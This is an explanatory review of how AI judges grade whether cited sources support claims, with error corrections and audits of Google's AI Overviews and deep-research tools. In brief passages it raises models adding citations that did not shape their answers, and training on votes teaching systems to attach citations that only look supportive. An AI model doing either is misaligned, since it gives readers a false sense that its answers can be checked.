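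Training on human labels helped more than using a larger model. FLAN-T5, a small model with 770 million parameters, averaged an F1 of 73.8% on four datasets after training on about 13,000 examples. GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step without such training, averaged 69.7%, and a trained version of it reached 77.7%. On *ExpertQA* no judge scored above 62%, probably in part because of the labels, many of which Seo and colleagues later found doubtful.

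Li and colleagues examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 66% to details the model overlooked or misread. In one case, the claim was that a man was once an important member of the Party "but became a traitor". According to the source, he was apparently a Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime". GPT-3.5 accepted the claim, although the source supports only its first half. A yes-or-no judge that makes this mistake counts partial support as full support.

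Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the human graders could read the whole page, while the models got only the excerpt that the graders had copied out. One example from Li and colleagues is a claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The excerpt says that by 2026 Ireland will not have been in the finals since a campaign 24 years earlier. Li and colleagues consider this too little to support the claim, but 24 years before 2026 is 2002. If "the finals" are those of the World Cup, the human label was right and GPT-3.5 made an arithmetic error.

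Stricter prompts, which told GPT-3.5 to break down the claim and check every detail, did little to improve its judgments because they mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Adding the user's question and the rest of the answer didn't help either, because the model sometimes rejected good evidence for not answering the question. But a judge still needs this context to understand statements such as "Yes, it is wrong."

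Results from this period also depended heavily on the data. Yue and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate when judging answers from New Bing. They warned against too much optimism, partly because New Bing also ran on GPT-4.

### Newer judges with three grades

The near-chance scores in the 2024 study came from a version of GPT-3.5 released in January 2024, and newer models do much better. In the 2026 study of clinical answers, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. On the 70 claims that two people also graded, its grades matched one person's 91.4% of the time (kappa 0.86) and the other's 88.6% of the time (kappa 0.81), about as well as the two people's grades matched each other.

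The clinical judge also did well on partial support. By the measure used earlier for single grades, its agreement with the two people was 90% and 88%, compared with 39% for GPT-4o at TREC. The tasks differ too much to credit the newer model with the whole improvement. The clinical judge read short quotes, and partial support was common in its sample, which the researchers had selected using the judge's own grades.

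In all 14 remaining disagreements, six with one person and eight with the other, the judge chose the lower grade. Both people accepted all 30 of its full grades, but they raised four or five of its 30 partial grades to full.

Other recent judges are too generous. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) tested a model that graded long, researched answers. The model and the researchers agreed on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim 69% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose full support and the researchers did not. Only the model chose full support for about 26% of all claims, and only the researchers did for about 5%, so the model's rate of full support would be roughly 22 percentage points higher. Many of the disagreements involved one system's unclear claims. Without that system, agreement rose to 75%.

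One judge was consistently stricter than people and another was much more lenient, so no standard adjustment works for all model-graded results. Researchers have to measure the direction and size of the error for each judge and task.

### Half marks on a pass-or-fail test

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes use a middle grade even when the instructions don't offer one. They built a long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims. Each of the report's 624 pairs of claims and citations then got two pass-or-fail decisions, one on whether the source was relevant and one on whether it supported the facts.

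One claim is that a Taylor series is "a finite sum of terms used to approximate functions near a point". The cited calculus textbook defines it as an infinite sum, so the citation passes on relevance but fails on factual support. On a three-grade scale, it would probably get partial support, because the textbook presumably confirms that Taylor series approximate functions.

To create the reference labels, Leung and colleagues had six models make all 1,248 decisions and a person review them. The models disagreed on 378 decisions. In 29% of these, at least one model gave a score of 0.5, although the prompt allowed only 0 or 1. The disagreements covered both relevance and factual support, and most were about relevance, so the 29% doesn't show how often models gave 0.5 for factual support. When scoring the results, the researchers treated 0.5 or more as a pass, so a claim with only half of its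 facts supported could count as fully supported.

The relevance prompt also mixed the two questions, because models had to judge whether the source provides "supporting information for the claims". Their judgments often differed on sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

Leung and colleagues then tested eight judges, two of which had also helped create the labels. The judges' kappas on factual support ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest, but the confidence intervals for all eight judges' F1 scores overlapped. More expensive judges were not reliably better, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest.

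A similar kappa can hide very different habits. The last two columns below follow from the published scores.

| Judge | Kappa | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted | Claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 18% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.59 | 47% | 2% | 12% |

According to the reference labels, 18% of claims should have passed. An audit with GPT-5.4-mini would report more than twice as much support as one with GPT-OSS-120B, even though both judges agree with the labels about equally well. The gap might be smaller on ordinary answers, since this benchmark is a single document full of deliberate errors.

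### The same answers scored from 3% to 18% unsupported

Goo and colleagues compared judges on answers without planted errors. Four open models answered questions about scientific literature, using the prompts of two published research systems or a simpler setup. Five automatic judges decided whether each cited passage supported its sentence. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%, depending on the judge.

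Differences between the answering systems account for a few percentage points of that range. But the spread was almost as wide when three of the judges graded the same 300 citations. AttrScore, a small model that Yue and colleagues trained for this task, flagged 4% of the citations as unsupported. GPT-4o flagged 7%, and an entailment model called DeBERTa-NLI flagged 18%.

Each pair of judges had an agreement of 0.90 to 0.96 on which citations were supported, but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag. These are the same single-grade measures as before, calculated separately for "supported" and "unsupported". The published figures also reveal how many flags the judges had in common:

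| Judges | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 27% | 39% |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 30% | 79% |
| DeBERTa-NLI and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 30% | 55% |

The last column shows the highest possible agreement, which two judges would reach if the shorter list of flags fell entirely within the longer one. AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI come fairly close to this limit. DeBERTa-NLI flagged nine of AttrScore's 13 citations, and the two disagree mainly because DeBERTa-NLI also flagged 44 others. The disagreement between AttrScore and GPT-4o is more serious because they flagged similar numbers of citations, but mostly different ones. Moving one judge's cutoff wouldn't bring their lists together.

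Goo and colleagues recorded only yes or no, so a citation that supported part of a claim had to count as one or the other. Some of the spread may therefore come from strict judges rejecting partial support that lenient judges accept. Without human grades for the 300 citations, we can't tell how much of the spread this explains, or whether 4% or 18% is closer to the truth.

### Why error rates don't transfer

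A judge's flag rate depends on two of its error rates as well as on the citations. Let *u* be the true share of unsupported citations. Let *R*, the judge's recall, be the share of supported citations that it accepts, and *S*, its specificity, the share of unsupported citations that it flags. The share of citations it flags, *f*, is then:

*f* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *R*) + *uS*

Suppose 20% of citations are unsupported, and the judge accepts 90% of supported citations and flags 80% of unsupported ones. It then flags 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 24% of all citations. The first term is the share of citations that are supported but flagged by mistake, and the second is the share that are unsupported and correctly flagged.

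Goo and colleagues measured *R* and *S* on 208 examples from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels. All their judges flag bad citations more often than good ones, so the predicted flag rate *f* is lowest when every citation is good, and it then equals 1 − *R*.

| Judge | *R* on SciFact | *S* on SciFact | Lowest predicted flag rate | Actual flag rate on the 300 citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
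| AttrScore | 90% | 54% | 10% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 54% | 7% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% | 75% | 18% |

If GPT-4o had performed as it did on SciFact, it would have flagged at least 54% of the 300 citations, even if all of them were good. It flagged only 7%. All three judges must have accepted good citations much more often on these answers than on SciFact, perhaps because the answers stayed closer to the wording of their sources, making the support easier to recognize.

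Goo and colleagues attribute much of the difference between judges to strict judges rejecting good citations. They may be right, but the SciFact figures can't show how much of the difference this explains, because flag rates calculated from them are several times higher than the actual rates.

### Correcting a rate for judge error

If a judge's error rates do apply to the answers under study, researchers can solve the formula for *u*:

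*u* = (*f* − (1 − *R*)) / (*R* + *S* − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 20%, the true rate. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes how to use it with language models by estimating *R* and *S* from a human-labeled sample.

The correction can produce impossible results if it uses error rates from the wrong dataset. With the SciFact figures, the corrected share of unsupported citations would be about −14% for AttrScore and −126% for GPT-4o. The share is negative whenever a judge flags fewer citations than its assumed false alarm rate alone would produce, a weakness that *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes for medical tests. Slightly wrong error rates are more dangerous because they give a plausible answer, whereas researchers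 can see that a negative share is wrong.

The correction also works poorly with weak judges. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), it becomes unstable when *R* + *S* − 1 is small. For DeBERTa-NLI on SciFact, this value is 0.22, so an error of one point in the flag rate becomes an error of about 4.5 points in the corrected rate.

If a judge misses most faults, a low flag rate doesn't show that most citations are sound. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found. A judge that caught one bad citation in five and never flagged a good one would flag 10% of citations when 50% were bad. If it flagged none, the true percentage of bad citations could still be almost anything.

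Partial support complicates the correction because a judge with three grades can mistake each grade for either of the others, which makes six kinds of error instead of two. Researchers need enough human labels to estimate all six error rates, but partial and no support are usually rarer than full support, so a random sample may contain few of either.

Another method avoids separate error rates. It takes the average human score on a labeled sample and adds the difference between the judge's average on all the citations and its average on that sample. Suppose that people find full support for 70% of 200 sampled citations, while the judge finds it for 80% of the sample and 84% of all the citations. The estimate is 70 + (84 − 80) = 74%. The method also works with half credit for partial support, since it only needs averages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refined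 version, PPI++, which gives the adjustment less weight when the judge's scores predict the human labels poorly.

A small human check can change the estimated gap between two models. In the clinical study, the judge graded 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's claims as fully supported and almost all the rest as partially supported. If people would raise four or five of every 30 partial grades to full, as they did in the sample, Claude's fully supported share rises to between 46% and 48%. GPT-5.4 had fewer partial grades, so its share rises only from 76.9% to about 80%, and its lead shrinks from 39 points to about 33. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that the judge was equally strict with both models, and 30 claims are too few to establish how strict it was.

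### Getting a middle grade from smaller claims

A yes-or-no judge can produce three grades if a statement is split into parts and each part is judged separately. *WiCE* used much the same rule with human graders. In the Macquarie Island example, the judge would accept the claim about humidity and reject the one about location, so the grade would be partial.

When a judge grades each claim separately, its mistakes tend to create false partial grades. Suppose each statement contains three claims and the judge is right about each claim 90% of the time, with independent errors. A fully supported statement gets the correct grade only if all three decisions are right, which happens 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. Nearly all the others get a partial grade. Statements with no support are wrongly graded as partial equally often.

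The effect on an audit can be large. Suppose the true shares match those in Liu and colleagues' released judgments (73% full, 17% partial and 10% none), and each partly supported statement has two supported claims out of three. This judge would report about 55% full, 38% partial and 8% none. Partial support would appear more than twice as common as it is, even though the judge is 90% accurate on single claims. Anyone who uses this method should therefore check the judge on single claims and also compare its final grades with human grades for whole statements.

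### Testing a judge where it will be used

The best way to test a judge is to compare its grades with human labels for answers from the systems under study, which gives much better evidence than a score from another dataset. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), an audit of citation failures in models that search the web, used GPT-4o mini as its judge for five classification tasks. Three people labeled 200 examples for each task, and the judge's kappa with the majority label was between 0.79 and 0.88. A full table of human and automatic grades would be better still, because kappa doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient.

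The sample also has to contain enough bad citations. If 10% of citations are unsupported, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 of them. If the judge catches 80% of those, the margin of error on that rate is about 18 points either way. Researchers can label extra citations that the judge flagged, as long as they also label some that it accepted and weight the results to match the full set. For online content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) similarly recommends drawing the labeled sample with the same sampling design as the data, because a convenience sample can give the wrong error rates.

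Goo and colleagues used human labels to choose a cutoff for AttrScore's scores, meant to catch at least 90% of unsupported citations. Suppose a researcher has 99 citations that people have labeled unsupported. The researcher sets the cutoff at their 90th-lowest score and flags any new citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation is like the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of catching it is at least 90%.

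The method worked when new citations resembled those used to set the cutoff. Goo and colleagues set the cutoff using unrelated passages from the same research papers, which are easy to reject, and it caught 90% of other passages of that kind. But it caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passages are on topic. A cutoff chosen for those harder cases raised the catch rate to 90%, but it also flagged about 46% of the citations in the systems' real answers, which people would then have to check.

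Goo and colleagues recommend labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the target system to set a new cutoff. But labeling only flagged citations would leave out the bad citations that the judge had accepted, so the new cutoff would be too low to catch others like them.

### Naming the judge with every rate

Goo and colleagues argue against comparing rates of unsupported citations from different papers unless the papers name the same judge and procedure. Readers need the model's name, version and prompt, the cutoff, how much of the source the model read, and whether partial support counted as a pass. The half marks in Leung and colleagues' study show that the treatment of partial support matters even for pass-or-fail judges.

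Naming the judge also lets readers check whether developers used it to tune the system. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that tuning a system with the judge that scores it inflates the score.

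## What later audits of cited answers found

Since 2023, researchers have reported support rates from 24% to 97% for AI-written answers. Most of these rates come from automatic judges, because the audits have grown too large for people to grade.

Three of the audits cover Google's AI Overviews in 2026. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) uses health questions, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) uses trending searches. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test that the AI company Oumi ran for The New York Times using short factual questions.

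Other researchers have tested deep-research tools, which run many searches and then write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public services from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and You.com. For *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues built their own research agents from 14 models. The table also includes the four open models that Goo and colleagues used to compare judges.

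| Audit | Systems and date | Sample | What the judge compared | Labels | Judge | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | 12,175 cited statements on health | Statement with the pages cited for it | Yes or no | HallOumi, a classifier | 47%, or 57% after correction |
| Goo and colleagues | Four open models, 2026 | Answers to scientific questions | Sentence with the cited passage | Yes or no | Five judges in turn | 82–97% |
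| Onweller and colleagues | 14 models as research agents, 2026 | Reports on 130 queries | Sentence with each cited page | Yes or no | A language model | 24–77% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | 98,020 claims from trending searches | Claim with every page the overview cites | Five labels | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89% |
| Webb | AI Overviews, February 2026 | 4,876 claims from factual questions | Claim with the linked excerpts | Several, reported as yes or no | HallOumi++, a newer classifier | 67% |
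| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five deep-research tools, August 2025 | 303 questions per tool | Statement with each cited page | Yes or no | GPT-5 | 50–79% |

No two rows have the same combination of questions, evidence and judge, so a higher rate in one row doesn't mean that its systems cite better. Comparisons within a row are safer. For example, Onweller and colleagues used the same queries and judge for all 14 models.

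None of these audits reports separate shares of full, partial and no support, so some of the "unsupported" statements may have partial support. In the clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, nearly all of the unsupported statements from Claude Opus 5 had partial support.

### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues found no adequate support for 11% of claims, Oumi for 33%, and Agnoli and colleagues for 43% to 53%. These differences are more likely due to the studies' methods than to changes in Google's citations, which would have had to improve greatly between February and March 2026 and then become far worse by September.

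The audits used different kinds of questions. More than a third of the overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample were about sports, where many pages tend to repeat the same results. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of over 4,000 difficult factual questions from OpenAI. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, and their questions averaged 44 words.

Agnoli and colleagues suggest that harder questions help explain why their support rate was so much lower than Xu and colleagues'. But support differed little with complexity in their own results, where HallOumi accepted 52% of cited statements for the least complex questions and 46% for the most complex. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, because Xu and colleagues found support for 95% of claims about health, although only 74 of their overviews were about health.

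The evidence given to the judge probably matters more. Xu and colleagues gave their judge the text of every readable page cited in the overview, and the median overview cited eight. A claim could therefore pass even if Google attached the wrong page to it, as long as another cited page supported it. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement only against its own citations. Oumi was stricter and used only the excerpts that Google's links highlight. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues widened the evidence in their clinical study from attached quotes to everything the model had read, one model's rate rose from 37% to 85%.

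Xu and colleagues' rate therefore applies to a reader willing to open all eight pages. A reader who follows only the link beside a doubtful sentence will get results closer to what Agnoli and colleagues measured.

### Correcting for a strict classifier

Agnoli and colleagues tested HallOumi against human judgments of 100 statements. People judged 67 statements to be supported, while HallOumi labeled 54 as supported. The two differed on 19 statements, 16 of which only the people judged to be supported. They agreed that one answer to a parent, who had asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, was unsupported. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

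These counts are enough to apply the Rogan–Gladen formula from the discussion of judge error. HallOumi accepted 51 of the 67 supported statements (*R* = 76%) and rejected 30 of the 33 unsupported ones (*S* = 91%). In the full audit it rejected 52.9% of statements, so the corrected share is:

*u* = (0.529 − 0.239) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 43.3%

That leaves the published estimate of 56.7% with support. A simpler method adjusts the human rate of 67% by the difference between the judge's rate on the full set (47.1%) and on the sample (54%), which gives 60.1%. A sample of 100 is too small to show which estimate is closer, and the published 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%.

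The way the researchers handled unreadable pages raises the reported support rate. If one of a statement's cited pages was unreadable, they counted the statement only if another cited page supported it. They set aside the other 2,618 statements as indeterminate. Before correction for HallOumi's strictness, the support rate would be 39% if all of these lacked support and 56% if all had it, compared with the reported 47%.

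The rate also leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation, which citation recall would count as failures. Recall is about 40% with the corrected support rate and the indeterminate statements still excluded. The average for the four engines in 2023 was 51.5%, but those engines answered many easier questions and people graded their answers by reading whole pages, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

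### What counts as unsupported

Xu and colleagues split the overviews into small claims and had Grok, a model from xAI, choose one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Claim in the overview | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same fact |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That end time for the 2025 ceremony, and a typical length |
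| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a film director | One source dates the film to 2023 and another to 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II is a crewed mission that orbits the Moon | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

The auditors count "clear" and "vague" claims as supported and the rest as unsupported. Counting "vague" claims as supported can be generous. In the Oscars example, a reader could estimate the end time from the sources, but no source gives it for 2026, so a strict grader might choose partial support or none. Without the "vague" claims, the support rate falls from 89% to 85%.

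Some claims labeled "incorrect" also have partial support. Sources on Artemis II presumably confirm that it has a crew, so they would support half of that claim and contradict the other half. Splitting answers into small claims makes such mixtures rarer but doesn't remove them.

Two people checked 100 of Grok's decisions, 20 for each label, and disagreed with only two. In both cases Grok's label overstated the support, once with "clear" and once with "vague". One error in 20 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 25% for that label. These two labels cover 89% of the claims, so if one in 20 of those claims belonged under an unsupported label, the share of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to about 15%.

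Other weaknesses in the method push the unsupported share up. The researchers didn't collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. Some claims may have looked unsupported because their evidence was on those pages. If the uncollected pages supported every claim marked unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

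Some claims also lacked support because the cited pages had changed. In the climate category, which consisted largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims had support. Google had shown current temperatures and forecasts, but the numbers had changed by the time the researchers collected the cited pages, often hours or days later. Claims about school closures had similar errors.

The splitting step also missed about one in six facts in a sample of 100 overviews. Nobody graded those facts, so including them could raise or lower the rate.

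### Rates for claims and rates for whole overviews

Oumi's headline figure was that 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. In the same answers, 67% of claims were supported. The overview figure is lower because an overview fails if even one of its claims lacks support.

Xu and colleagues calculated a similar figure and found that every claim had support in 42% of overviews. The two audits nearly agree on this measure, although their rates for single claims differ by 22 points. The agreement is mostly coincidental, because Xu and colleagues extracted about 13 claims per overview and Oumi about three, so each overview in Xu and colleagues' audit had many more chances to contain an unsupported claim.

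Unsupported claims also tend to cluster in the same overviews. If each claim had an independent 89% chance of support, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported. The actual share was almost twice as high.

### Did a new model make Google's citations worse?

Oumi ran its test in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 for complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. A New York Times article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reported that 37% of correct answers were "ungrounded" in October and 56% in February. An answer was ungrounded if at least one of its claims lacked full support from the linked pages.

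Webb's breakdown suggests that the 37% figure for Gemini 2 is a share of all overviews rather than of correct ones only. The comparison covers 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both rounds. With Gemini 2, 52% of these overviews were correct and fully supported and 37% were correct but had an unsupported claim, which adds up to the 89% that were correct. Among correct overviews, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%.

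The increase is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't establish that Gemini 3 uses sources less accurately. If the newer overviews contained more claims, more overviews would fail even with the same error rate per claim, and Webb doesn't give the number of claims for each model. The 158 questions are also a small and unusual part of the 4,326 that Oumi tried, because Oumi kept only overviews for which it could find a highlighted excerpt behind every link.

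Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and that its questions don't resemble real searches. Wrong answers in the test would distort Oumi's accuracy figures but not its support figures, because the judge didn't need the correct answer to decide whether a page supported a claim. The objection about unrealistic questions applies to both sets of figures.

One of the article's examples would be hard to grade under any set of labels. Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog that was inexact about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Liu and colleagues' graders could have marked the Wikipedia page as both supporting and refuting the claim. Xu and colleagues would presumably have called the claim ambiguous and counted it as unsupported.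 A lenient yes-or-no judge could have accepted it.

### Deep-research tools

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked each of nine services 303 questions. Some were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. GPT-5 compared each statement in an answer with every source the service listed, whether or not the statement cited it. This method can distinguish a bad citation from a statement that no listed source supports.

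| Service | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

In the ordinary search modes of Bing, Perplexity and You.com, 40% to 68% of citations supported their statements, and 23% to 47% of relevant statements had no support from any listed source.

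Some of the figures for deep research are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements, of which about seven were relevant to the question. If 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support, a typical report contained less than one that was supported. Yet it had about six citations, 58% of which were supposedly accurate. Most of the accurate citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, a category meant for introductions and conclusions.

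There are other oddities. Three different measures for GPT-5 deep research come to exactly 87.5%, and the accuracy of Gemini's citations is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. In a test of 100 cases, the judge's decisions correlated only moderately (0.62) with human labels. The results are good evidence that the services differed widely in August 2025, but not of any one service's exact rate.

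An uncited claim can still have evidence behind it. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that 613 people had donated. They found that some claims came from pages the model had retrieved but never cited, so a reader can't confirm those claims from the answer.

Systems that divide work among several models can lose citations between steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a research agent whose notes cited a 1992 Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter. The agent that wrote the final report paraphrased the note but dropped the citation. In another case, the report cited a different document from the one in the notes. Someone who graded only the finished reports would see a missing citation and a doubtful one, but couldn't tell that the research agent had done its job.

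### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues checked separately whether each link works, whether the page is on the same topic, and whether it supports the facts it is cited for. For GPT-5.4, all the links worked and 94% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the facts. Factual support was highest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 77%, and lowest for GPT-OSS-120B, at 24%.

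A quick look at a cited page would therefore give most readers too much confidence. The relevance scores are also less certain than they appear. Leung and colleagues tested eight judges on the same criteria and found that their kappas with the reference labels for relevance ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. Seven of the eight had a lower kappa for relevance than any judge had for factual support.

Onweller and colleagues also let two models make more tool calls per report, from 2 up to 150. The table gives the share of citations with factual support.

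| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They summarize this as a fall of about 42%, which is the average of two falls in percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models got worse, but by such different amounts that they are a weak basis for a general figure, and the average does not cover the other 12 models.

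Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. A model that has to combine more pages is more likely to mix up facts or attach them to the wrong source. Relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, which fits this explanation, because a model that confuses two pages on the same topic still cites a relevant one.

But Onweller and colleagues' rule for matching citations to sentences could produce some of the same pattern. If a passage ends with a citation, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model writes longer passages after more research, more of its sentences would be judged against a page cited only for a later sentence. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many sentences each citation covered at each depth. Repeating the analysis with only the sentence next to each citation would show how much of the fall remains.

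Goo and colleagues found much higher rates because their task was easier. They gave their four models a fixed set of retrieved passages and used prompts from OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that answer questions from scientific papers. The models didn't have to search the web, and the judges read the same passages as the models, so broken links, changed pages and evidence hidden in a long page couldn't lower the rates.

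### Support and accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. The correlation between these scores and how well an overview's citations supported it was practically zero (0.01). Overviews without sources scored about as well as those with them.

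One possible reason is that Gemini relied on what it had learned in training and added citations that didn't shape the answer, which Wallat and colleagues describe as post-rationalization. Agnoli and colleagues mention this possibility but couldn't test it because they had no answers from the same model without search.

Another possible explanation is that the accuracy scores penalized omissions, while a support judge grades only what the answer says. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and false statements for only 11%. An overview can have perfect citations and still omit a warning sign that a physician considers essential.

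Support and accuracy were more closely related in Oumi's test. Cited sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews, compared with about half of those in incorrect ones. This makes sense for short factual questions, because the answer may be one of only three claims, and a good source usually won't support a wrong answer. When asked for the date the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google's overview said there was no record of his induction but linked to the organization's website, which lists him.

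### What readers do with the citations

The browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues showed that few readers of AI Overviews open the cited sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews also reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, while people reported being no more satisfied with their searches.

Citations can still influence people who never open them. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues in which people trusted AI answers more when the answers included citations. In the Search Arena votes, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage for an answer as supporting ones. Training a system on such votes could therefore teach it to add citations that don't make its answers easier to check.

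Long lists of sources may have a similar effect. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, YouChat's deep-research mode listed an average of 57 sources per report but left about two thirds of them uncited in the text. A reader who took the length of the list as a sign of care would be misled, and one who wanted to check a statement would have to guess which source to open.

In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, 18% of overviews on the riskiest health questions had no sources, compared with 6% on the least risky. Much of this difference may be due to question length, because questions averaged 74 words when the overview had no sources and 41 when it had them. Among shorter questions, missing sources were less common and less concentrated in the high-risk group.

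### Citations written by people

People also cite sources that don't support what they write, so a machine's error rate should be compared with a human one. Kamoi and colleagues' *WiCE* provides one possible baseline, using data from Wikipedia. The cited web pages fully supported 56% of the smaller claims in its development set.

On these figures, Wikipedia's editors did about as well as Google's AI Overviews did in Agnoli and colleagues' audit, and much worse than AI Overviews did in Xu and colleagues' audit. Neither comparison is fair, because the Wikipedia sample left out easy sentences. Wikipedia's true rate is probably higher than 56%, but we can't tell from the data by how much.

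The grading scales also differed, with people grading the Wikipedia claims on three levels while most of the automatic judges gave a yes or a no. Counting partial support as a pass would raise the Wikipedia figure to 74%. The same change might raise the AI rates by a larger or smaller amount, since the audits don't report how many of their failures were partial.

Wikipedia also lets editors leave uncontroversial facts uncited, so its cited claims may be those that somebody has challenged or might challenge. Google's overviews cite sources for routine facts too, such as the date of a game, which are easy to support.

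For a fair baseline, researchers could have people answer the same questions as the search engine, with the same web access and the same instruction to cite every factual statement. Graders would then judge both sets of answers using saved copies of the pages, without knowing who or what wrote each answer.
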